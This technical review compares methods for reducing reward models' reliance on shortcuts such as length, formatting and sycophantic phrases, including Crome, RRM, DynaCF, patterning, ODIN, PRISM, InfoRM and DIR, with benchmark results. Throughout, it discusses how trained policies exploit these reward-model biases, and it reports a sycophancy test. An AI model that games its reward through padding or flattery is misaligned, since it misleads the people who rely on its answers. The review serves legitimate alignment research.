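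Results on RewardBench 2 were also mixed.

| Domain | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74% | 55.79% | 65.26% |
| Precise instructions | 33.75% | 37.50% | 31.87% |
| Mathematics | 63.93% | 66.12% | 61.75% |
| Safety | 54.89% | 57.33% | 66.67% |
| Focus | 58.59% | 75.15% | 73.94% |
| Ties | 77.94% | 79.90% | 81.86% |
| Overall | 57.97% | 61.97% | 63.56% |

Crome has the highest overall score and does best on factuality, safety and ties. It does worse than the plain model on precise instructions and mathematics, although it gained 8.5 points on RewardBench's reasoning category. A model can evidently be sensitive to the attributes in a rubric and still miss some kinds of error.

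### Extra data and the oracle's own judgement

Crome trains on more examples than the plain model and uses a capable oracle, and either could explain its gains. To test the first explanation, the developers gave RRM 25% and 50% more data, but its RewardBench accuracy stayed between 82.5% and 82.8%, compared with 87.9% for Crome. When they cut Crome's dataset by a fifth and by a third, its accuracy stayed close to 86%. The amount of data therefore can't explain the difference. The oracle's rewrites cost about $120 in the main experiment, on top of roughly $300 to train a model like RRM.

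To see whether Crome simply copies the oracle's judgement, the developers asked the two oracles to judge RewardBench pairs directly, without rubrics.

| | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.96% | 93.58% | 69.08% | 86.28% | 90.91% |
| Crome using Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.90% | 97.49% | 72.70% | 86.96% | 94.55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.96% | 93.85% | 66.45% | 86.08% | 85.45% |
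| Crome using Gemma 3 27B | 85.20% | 97.21% | 68.75% | 83.51% | 91.13% |

Both reward models beat their oracles on average, and the developers conclude that Crome does more than copy the oracles. This is convincing for reasoning, where the lead is 3.6 to 5.7 points. On safety, Crome is only about level with Gemini and 2.6 points below Gemma. Safety is also where Crome gains most over RRM, so much of that gain could come from the oracle's ability to recognise harmful answers. Crome also learned from UltraFeedback's labels, so an average above the oracle's doesn't show how much the rewrites contributed.

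Crome's results depend on the quality of its oracle. Replacing Gemini with the weaker Gemma as the oracle cut Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench from 5.3 points to 2.6, and Crome fell behind RRM on Chat-Hard.

### Selecting answers with Crome

For the best-of-N evaluation, the developers sampled answers from Gemma 2 9B to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts. The pairwise reward model compared two answers at a time, carrying the winner into the next comparison. GPT-4 then compared Crome's final choice with another reward model's, following instructions to prioritize content over style and length.

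With four candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of comparisons and the plain model's in 13.9%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome won about two thirds of the untied comparisons in both cases, so its lead widened because the reward models disagreed more often. The results against RRM were almost identical.

Selecting from more candidate answers made responses to harmful prompts less safe with all three reward models. When the number of candidates increased from two to 32, the rate at which selected answers complied with harmful requests in WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the plain model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. The rise was smallest with Crome, and its rate of refusing harmless requests was about the same as the others'.

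### Training a policy with Crome

The developers also used each reward model to train Gemma 2 9B with three rounds of online DPO. In every round, the policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. This comparison also included ODIN, which separates length from quality. They evaluated the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
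|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

Crome's policy has the highest length-controlled win rate, but its answers are only 3.6% shorter than those of the plain model's policy. Adjusting for length still lowers its win rate by 18.6 points, compared with 25.3 for the plain model's policy. If nearly all its answers are longer than the baseline's, the length-controlled rate is also an extrapolation.

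The long answers are surprising given Crome's accuracy when the correct answer is shorter, but the two tests compare different kinds of answers. In the RewardBench pairs, the shorter answer is correct and the longer one is wrong, so a reward model that recognises the error can choose correctly despite some remaining length bias. When a policy writes four answers of similar quality, even a small bonus for length can decide which one scores highest, and three rounds of training can amplify its effect. Some of the extra length may be useful detail. ODIN's policy wrote answers about half as long but had the lowest win rate, with or without the adjustment for length.

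## Other ways to change or reweight the preference data

Crome needs a capable language model to name the causal attributes of every prompt and rewrite answers to vary those attributes. Trainers who lack such a model, or don't trust it, can change or reweight the preference data in other ways. These methods differ mainly in what the trainer must already have. Some need only the preference data, while others also need an edit that changes only the suspected attribute, a judge of factual agreement, or a benchmark that exposes the bias.

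### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM, the main baseline for Crome, needs no list of attributes and no rewriting. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) based it on the idea that a preference should depend on how well an answer suits its prompt, whereas an answer's length and layout stay the same when it is paired with a different prompt. They therefore add pairs in which an answer written for the prompt beats one taken from another prompt, even if the winner lost its original comparison. They also add pairs in which both answers come from other prompts, and treat these as ties.

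A small example shows how this balances spurious attributes. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have 200 and 100 words for prompt A, and 300 and 150 words for prompt B. The longer answer wins both original pairs. The added pairs compare each answer with both answers from the other prompt. A's 200-word answer beats B's 300-word answer when the prompt is A and loses to it when the prompt is B. Every combination reverses this way, so the longer answer wins four of the eight added pairs, and six of the ten pairs in the combined data. The same argument applies to bold text, tone or any other attribute that depends only on the answer and not on the prompt, including ones that nobody has noticed.

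The added pairs weaken the length shortcut but don't remove it, because longer answers keep their advantage in the original pairs. The reward model also learns little from the added pairs about the difference between a good and a mediocre answer to the same question, because both beat the answers borrowed from other prompts. It can rank these pairs correctly by checking whether the answer is on topic, which it could do partly by rewarding answers that repeat words from the prompt.

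Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a pairwise reward model built on Gemma 2 9B by 3.54 points, from 80.61% to 84.15%. The length-controlled win rate of policies trained with DPO on each model's choices rose more, from 33.46% to 52.49%. In the comparison with Crome, RRM's gain on RewardBench was smaller than 3.54 points for the pairwise model and larger for the Bradley-Terry model, so the benefit seems to vary with the setup.

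The test is harder when the unwanted attribute accompanies better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran RRM on such data in *Alignment Tampering*. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers with the unwanted attribute still rose from 19% to as much as 67%, while the win rate over the starting policy reached only 70%.

RRM's main drawback is longer training, since it keeps many of the added pairs even after filtering. *Selective Tie Learning* also points out that the theory of tie training does not cover RRM's ties, because two answers borrowed from different prompts usually differ in content as well as style.

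### Varying length and content separately

If the trainer already knows that length is the problem, they can build pairs that target it directly. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. The first kind shows the reward model that length alone should not matter, and the second shows it a difference in content that length cannot explain. The paper reports that the resulting reward models favoured length less and that policies trained on them wrote more concise answers.

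In the earlier two-feature example, the combination reduces the relative weight on length more than either addition alone. Suppose the trainer adds one tie with a large length difference and one equal-length quality pair for each original pair, with the same sizes as before. The weights on quality and length become $(1.329, 0.017)$, so length counts about 1% as much as quality, down from 26%. Ties alone gave 5%, and equal-length quality pairs alone gave 6%.

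These figures assume perfect edits. If shortening an answer removes useful examples, the "similar content" pairs teach the reward model to ignore that the examples are missing. The method also does not correct for formatting bias unless the trainer builds a separate set of pairs for it.

### Choosing which ties to train on

A trainer with a pool of ties can use all of them or only the most useful. *Selective Tie Learning* offers two ways to choose, both starting from a model trained on the ordinary pairs.

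If this model already gives two tied responses equal scores, the tie provides no training signal, because the gradients from the two possible labels cancel. At a margin of 2, the average gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.38, and training moves the scores closer together.

The size of the push isn't everything, because its direction matters too. Where headings and length go together, for example, lowering the weight on headings may lead the ordinary pairs to raise the weight on length. The more thorough selection rule, called influence, therefore estimates how far each tie would reduce the model's total reliance on spurious attributes after the rest of the training data has reacted. It needs the gradient of every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The cheaper rule ranks ties by the absolute value of the margin, which takes only a forward pass. If the spurious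 differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as those in the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to

$$m \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a margin of 3 is then worth about six times as much as one with a margin of 1.

The main experiments trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs and ties selected from a set of 2,000. The hotel task was similar to Moya and colleagues', with seven irrelevant fields that usually tracked quality. Each tie paired a hotel with a copy whose irrelevant fields came from another hotel. In the emoji task, the safe answer was always preferred and usually contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one. Each tie paired a safe answer with the same text without its diamonds.

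| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, no correlation | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, no correlation | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels with a reversed correlation was 30.5%. Adding ties raised it, but a model that had learned to dislike diamonds would also do well on that test. Accuracy also rose in the rows without a correlation, so the ties did more than reverse the shortcut. Influence did about as well as the margin rule on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis, which makes its extra computation hard to justify.

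Using the whole pool was still better than using the best quarter of it. Selection is therefore useful when something limits the number of ties, such as training time or the hours people can spend checking that the two answers are equally good. Checking matters more after selection than before it, because ranking by margin can put false ties at the top. These experiments made their ties by exact edits, but with natural answers a large margin may reflect a real difference in quality that the trainer missed.

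The result also depended, surprisingly, on which model training started from. Retraining from the original language model on pairs and ties together cut the average squared margin on held-out hotel ties from 27.4 to 0.5. Continuing from the model already trained on ordinary pairs raised it to 32.8, even though accuracy on hotels without a correlation improved from 73.4% to 86.9%. A trainer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the shortcut was weaker.

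### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Some datasets already contain ties that are mislabeled as preferences. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, met this problem while teaching language models new facts from documents. They used a reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own reply as the rejected one, but on questions about a collection of long stories, about two thirds of the model's replies were factually right. In one pair, both answers picked the correct option and differed mainly in length (76 words against 116) and layout. Standard DPO would still push the model away from its own correct reply.

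Their method asks a judge, GPT-5 mini, whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, the pair keeps its label. If not, the pair differs only in style, and the method swaps its label. With $p$ as the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, each swapped pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose two pairs out of five have a factual difference, so each of the three swapped pairs has a weight of 2/3. If every pair would push the model one unit towards the reference style before swapping and weighting, the total push is now $2 - 3 \times \frac{2}{3} = 0$. The push towards correct facts remains because it comes from the two unswapped pairs.

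The cancellation requires the average style difference between preferred and rejected answers to be the same in both groups. That is plausible here, since all the preferred answers follow one template and all the rejected ones come from one model. If wrong answers were 100 words longer than the reference and right ones only 40 words longer, the cancellation would fail and a push towards short answers would remain. Yamamoto and Kawahara checked one such risk, the mix of multiple-choice and free-text questions, and found a residual below 0.5% of one group's push. The assumption is much less safe for ordinary preference data, which come from many writers and models.

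Even when it holds, the cancellation is exact only at the start of training. The two-feature approximation shows what happens later. Suppose every preferred answer has one more unit of reference style than the rejected answer, and those with a factual advantage are also one unit better. The weights then settle as follows for any value of $p$.

| Labels on the pairs that differ only in style | Weight on quality | Weight on style |
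|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 0 | 2 |
| Random | 2 | 0 |
| Swapped, with weight $p/(1-p)$ | 4 | −2 |

Unchanged, the labels train the model only on style. Swapping them removes the model's initial bias towards the reference style, but with enough training the model starts to penalize that style. Random labels, as in tie training, leave the model with no preference for or against it. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their method relies on stopping early and that they haven't compared it with random labels. Swapping also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge overlooks an error, a random label only obscures the difference between the answers, while a swapped label trains the model to prefer the wrong one.

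The method worked well in the paper's own setting. On the story questions, accuracy rose from 56.2% before preference training to 59.2% at the best checkpoint and ended at 58.0%. Standard DPO never exceeded 56.5%, and a version of DPO that corrects only for length reached 57.3%. Three runs of the new method averaged 58.6% at their best checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its advantage over the length correction is uncertain. The gain over standard DPO was clearer on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, where accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after standard DPO and 98.2% after the style-debiased version.

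This method requires one judge call per pair and no rewriting. But these experiments measure how well a policy recalls facts, and nobody has shown that a separate reward model trained this way resists length or formatting shortcuts.

### Lowering the weight of pairs that depend on style

A gentler option keeps every label but reduces the influence of suspicious pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases in the preferred answer, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. If the margin changes a lot, the reward model was relying on surface cues to rank that pair.

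Let $m$ be the original margin and $m_k$ the margin after the $k$-th of $K$ edits. The sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu_{\text{flip}}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The last part is the share of edits after which the rejected answer scores higher, multiplied by a penalty $\mu_{\text{flip}}$. The pair's Bradley-Terry loss then gets the weight

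$$w = \max(w_{\min},\ 1 - \gamma s)$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and $w_{\min} = 0.1$ in the experiments. Take a pair with a margin of 0.8 that falls to 0.5 without bold text and to 0.3 without a stock opening. The average change is 0.4, so the pair keeps 60% of its weight. Pairs without a usable edit keep all of it.

The formulas have two drawbacks. First, the score depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward in this example would cut the weight to 0.2 without changing any ranking. Second, the penalty applies whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the original margin was negative too. Pairs in which the model wrongly scores a plain, correct answer below a polished one would correct the shortcut, but they can lose weight even when no edit changes anything.

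Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. These are the RM-Bench results:

| Model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley-Terry | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Accuracy rose on Hard and Normal without falling on Easy, which suggests that the reward models also became better at recognising errors. But much of the shortcut remains, since the smaller model is still 41 points less accurate on Hard than on Easy, compared with 50 before. One reason to expect this, given by Yamamoto and Kawahara, is that lowering the weight of some pairs doesn't stop the others from pushing the model towards style.

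On the smaller model, reweighting improved Hard accuracy only when Liu and colleagues updated the scores during training. Computing them once before training gave 38.5%, below ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcut, so its margins are a poor guide to which pairs will reinforce it. Computing the scores once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, still slightly below ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.4% as they updated the scores more often, and reached 50.0% with updates throughout training.

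A trainer must therefore score the edited answers repeatedly during training, although rules can produce the edits beforehand with little compute. The trainer must also know which surface features to neutralise. DynaCF edits only the preferred answer, so it misses shortcuts in the rejected one. An edit that removes useful content will also make a sound pair look suspicious.

### Reweighting towards a benchmark target

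In patterning, the trainer chooses a benchmark on which the shortcut causes errors and specifies how the losses on it should change. The trainer doesn't have to describe the shortcut or edit any answers. Wang and colleagues used the three RM-Bench splits and specified a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard.

To find out which training pairs would produce this change, they took the trained reward model and sampled 400 slightly altered versions of it. They recorded the loss of each version on the training pairs and on the benchmark. If versions with a lower loss on a particular pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to training pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance across the versions:

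$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\right]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. With a table $\chi$ of these values for every benchmark loss and pair, they computed the weights

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

Here $d\mu$ is the requested change in the benchmark losses, $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse that gives the smallest reweighting expected to produce it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and they swapped the labels for those pairs. They then retrained the reward model from the start.

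Over five runs, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points and Normal accuracy by 1.5. This narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17, a much larger reduction than DynaCF's, though DynaCF also raised Normal accuracy. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat prompts but barely moved on code. Because the target came from the same benchmark as the test, these figures are weaker evidence than a gain on unseen data would be. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points, and Wang and colleagues had also consulted that benchmark when they chose their settings.

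The weights tended to be lower when the preferred answer was longer, with a correlation of −0.23. This raises the question of whether a simple reweighting by length would do as well. Wang and colleagues tried one in a single run:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
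| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Reweighting by length reversed the reward model's bias, so that it did better when the wrong answer had the richer style, and lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. But this was a very strong intervention. A pair's weight fell by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which the preferred answer's length advantage exceeded the average. Beyond 0.4 standard deviations the weight was negative, which swapped the label. Only pairs more than one standard deviation from the average kept their normal weight. Wang and colleagues note that they didn't tune this baseline, so a milder version might do much better. The comparison rules out this crude length correction, but it is still unclear how much of patterning's benefit a careful one could match.

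Patterning made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the right answer is a helpful explanation and the wrong one is a refusal. On the Easy split of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. When the team reset their weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard was unchanged.

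They also tried a more detailed target, with separate losses for each type of prompt. This limited the fall in accuracy on the harmless questions in Easy to 1.7 points, but the overall gain on Hard shrank to 10.2 points and the drop on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points. Evidently, a more detailed target protects accuracy only on what it includes.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Computing the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, not counting retraining. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, so trainers can reuse them within a model family. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so a trainer who changes model family would probably have to recompute the susceptibilities.

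## Adding invariance penalties or separate reward heads

A trainer can also change the reward model's loss or architecture instead of the preference pairs. Some methods add a penalty that grows as the reward depends more on a shortcut. Others split the model's representation of an answer and compute the reward from only one part. Neither approach needs rewritten answers, but most methods require the trainer to name the shortcut and measure it in every answer. They also depend heavily on the Bradley-Terry loss for sensitivity, because a model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy any length penalty.

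### ODIN's two heads

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early method of this kind. A standard reward model ends in a linear layer, called a head, that turns its representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has one head for quality and one for length, and during training the reward is the sum of their scores, $r_Q + r_L$. In simplified form, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m_Q + m_L) + \lambda\left(|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)\right)$$

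where $m_Q$ and $m_L$ are the margins from the two heads, $\ell$ is the length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The penalty pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the correlation between the length score and length towards one. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

Only the Bradley-Terry term protects sensitivity, and it applies to the sum of the heads, not to the quality head's score, which the policy will optimise. If labellers chose an answer for its extra detail, the length head can account for that choice, and the quality head then learns little from it. This may be why ODIN was less accurate than a standard reward model on WebGPT and why its policy had the lowest win rates in Crome's tests.

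### Why zero correlation is not invariance

ODIN's penalty measures correlation, which can differ a lot from invariance. The table gives three possible rewards for each of four answers to one prompt, where longer answers tend to be better. The reward for quality alone equals the answer's quality.

| Answer | Words | Reward for quality alone | Reward for length alone | Quality minus 0.8 per 100 words |
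|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| C | 300 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with length | | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone pads answer C to 400 words without improving it. The reward based only on quality stays at 2, as invariance requires, while the reward based only on length rises from 0 to 1. A correlation penalty would still count against the quality reward and miss the length reward, because the length reward favours very short and very long answers equally.

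The last column shows the scores if training forces the correlation to zero by subtracting a fixed amount per word. Best-of-N now returns B instead of the best answer, D, and A outscores C even though it is worse. The correction has penalised quality because quality and length were correlated. In practice the penalty competes with the Bradley-Terry loss, so training rarely removes the correlation completely, but the penalty still shifts scores in this direction.

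In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues argue that any invariant reward must be independent of length. This follows from their causal diagram, which assumes that length is unrelated to the parts of an answer it doesn't influence. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, this assumption is false, and a reward for accuracy alone will correlate with length.

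### Matching the scores of short and long answers

Wang and colleagues penalise any difference between the score distributions of short and long answers, not just a linear trend. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel $k$, a function that is large when two scores are close and small when they are far apart. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

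where $u$ and $u'$ are scores drawn from $P$, and $v$ and $v'$ are scores drawn from $Q$. If scores within each group are more alike than scores from different groups, the result is positive. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and add the MMD for every pair of bins, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, to the Bradley-Terry loss. With two bins in the four-answer example, the penalty is zero because the reward for length alone gives scores of 1 and 0 to the short answers and 0 and 1 to the long ones. Four bins would reveal the difference, but with finer bins, each has fewer answers from which to estimate a distribution. Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins.

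This unconditional version also penalises a reward that measures only quality if the longer answers are better. The conditional version compares bins separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones. Suppose labellers prefer 60% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones. If a reward model scores every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, the average score is 0.6 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so the unconditional penalty is positive. The conditional penalty is zero, because all preferred answers score 1 and all rejected answers score 0, whatever their length.

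Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that an MMD penalty can push together the scores of answers that really differ. They describe the penalty as comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. Wang and colleagues don't do this, but the objection still applies to their penalty when the bins differ in quality.

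For length, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca dataset and plotted the results of many policies, including 60 with the conditional penalty and 56 from a standard reward model with various settings of a simple length penalty. Both causal versions had higher win rates against the starting policy than the standard model did, but the plot doesn't give a single number for the gain. They also used their reward models to rank 50 answers to each prompt. Stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking, which could mean that the reward model stopped rewarding length or that it began rewarding brevity.

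Their sycophancy test used questions in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. In the training pairs, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20%. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses per prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the standard reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

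This measure can exaggerate the improvement. If a policy used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt, all 50 responses would contain it only about 22% of the time. Also, the user was always right, so the test measures the use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false beliefs.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The conditional version reduced the bias on both Yelp and IMDB film reviews. It raised average accuracy on Yelp from about 70% to 98%, but on IMDB reviews that mentioned the concept, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 57.6%, not far above guessing. The unconditional version reached 88.0% on the same IMDB reviews but left more of the bias. A lower bias score can therefore come with a large loss of sensitivity, which the Bradley-Terry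 term did not prevent here.

### PRISM's kernel term and correlation penalty

PRISM, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, handles several named shortcuts at once. Programs measure length and lexical diversity (the share of words in an answer that are distinct), while GPT-4o rates attributes such as sycophancy and tone from 0 to 10. For each attribute $j$, a kernel compares the values $\Phi_j$ of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

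$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the values move apart. $K$ is 1 when the answers match on every attribute and close to 0 when they differ greatly on all of them. The full loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

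where $m$ is the margin and $\rho$ is again the correlation across a batch.

The kernel $K$ is largest when the two answers have the same shortcut attributes, and it doesn't depend on which answer is longer. In effect, the kernel term requires a larger margin on pairs that look alike, although Ye and colleagues describe it as subtracting the effect of the shortcuts from the margin. This may help sensitivity, because surface features can't explain the label on such a pair. The effect is small, though: with $\lambda_1$ at its highest value of 0.1 and a margin of 1, a perfect match increases the gradient by about 7%.

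The squared correlation is the part that directly opposes shortcuts, but it has the weakness shown by the four answers. For length, it would be 0.64 for the reward based on quality alone and zero for the reward based on length alone. Including GPT-4o's helpfulness rating among the extracted shortcut features makes this worse, because the formula then penalises a reward model for scoring more helpful answers higher.

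On RewardBench, PRISM reached 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size trained on the same collection of datasets. On RM-Bench, Ye and colleagues found that PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while a standard model's scores correlated strongly with length. But PRISM's accuracy on that benchmark still fell from 90.6% on Easy to 76.3% on Normal and 46.9% on Hard, a total drop of 44 points. Skywork-Reward, an open model of the same size, fell from 89.0% to 74.7% and 46.6%, a slightly smaller drop of 42 points.

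A reward model can evidently pass the correlation test and still score polished wrong answers above plain correct ones, probably because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, which can hide a preference for length or style among answers to the same prompt. The Normal score suggests that PRISM detects errors at least as well as its competitors, so it seems to have kept its sensitivity. The benchmark gains do not show whether the penalties are responsible, since the competing models used different training data or methods.

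### InfoRM's information bottleneck

A trainer who can't list the shortcuts could instead limit how much the reward model knows about each answer. InfoRM (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compresses the representation $h$ into a short, noisy code $z$ and computes the reward from that code. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $q(z \mid h)$ is the distribution of the code for a given answer. The KL term is zero when every answer has the same standard normal code, which would carry no information. Training therefore keeps information only if it improves the predicted preferences by more than it costs.

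A general bottleneck should remove details unrelated to the labels, but length often predicts the labels and takes very little information to encode. Li and colleagues point out that such a bottleneck therefore can't guarantee that any particular bias is removed.

Compression can also discard information the reward model needs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained policies on mathematics problems with several reward models. The policy trained with InfoRM averaged 48.0% accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, compared with 66.9% before reinforcement learning and 67.8% with a standard reward model. Many of its solutions were cut short or lacked the required final answer, so the reward model had evidently failed to penalise incomplete work. The experiment used InfoRM's recommended settings, and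 a weaker bottleneck might have done better.

### DIR and the question of which answer is longer

Li and colleagues introduced DIR, which again targets named shortcuts but measures dependence with mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent. A small classifier takes the difference between the representations of the preferred and rejected answers, $\Delta h = h_w - h_l$, and predicts a label $b$ that records whether the preferred answer is longer. The reward model learns representations that make this prediction harder, so it is penalised for encoding which answer is longer rather than the exact length of either.

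For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate of mutual information is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \left[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\right]$$

where $q$ is the classifier's predicted probability. It compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier gives 90% to the correct label every time, the estimate is $-0.11 + 1.20 = 1.10$. If it gives 50% to each label, the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\lambda$ times this estimate. The printed formula for the added loss has a minus sign that would reward dependence on length, but the surrounding text describes minimising it, so the sign is probably a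 misprint.

The penalty discourages margins that depend on which answer is longer. It does not discourage the model from scoring preferred answers higher, because $\Delta h$ always subtracts the rejected answer from the preferred one. This makes it weaker than a requirement that all scores be independent of length, but it can still penalize real differences in quality if longer preferred answers tend to be better by a wider margin. It would also have no effect if the preferred answer were longer in every pair, because $b$ would never vary and the penalty would be zero for any reward model.

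Li and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on Skywork's preference data. The correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench was 0.533 with standard training and 0.468 with DIR, so most of the correlation remained. They also trained models with both methods on HelpSteer3 after adding a sycophantic phrase to 40% of the data.

| Training data | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
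| Skywork | DIR for length, $\lambda = 1$ | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| Skywork | DIR for length, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |
| HelpSteer3 with added phrase | Bradley-Terry | 89.0% | 72.8% | 39.9% |
| HelpSteer3 with added phrase | DIR for length | 88.7% | 72.4% | 44.3% |
| HelpSteer3 with added phrase | DIR for length and sycophancy | 88.0% | 75.1% | 46.9% |

On the HelpSteer3 data, DIR for length improved Hard accuracy by 4.4 points with almost no loss on the other splits. Adding a second classifier for sycophancy also raised Normal accuracy, which is some evidence that the model got better at recognising errors. On the Skywork data, a penalty ten times stronger raised Hard accuracy by 16.5 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 14.1 and Normal accuracy by 2.3, a trade-off close to that of patterning. Li and colleagues found that the strong penalty also substantially reduced RewardBench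 accuracy, and they used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments.

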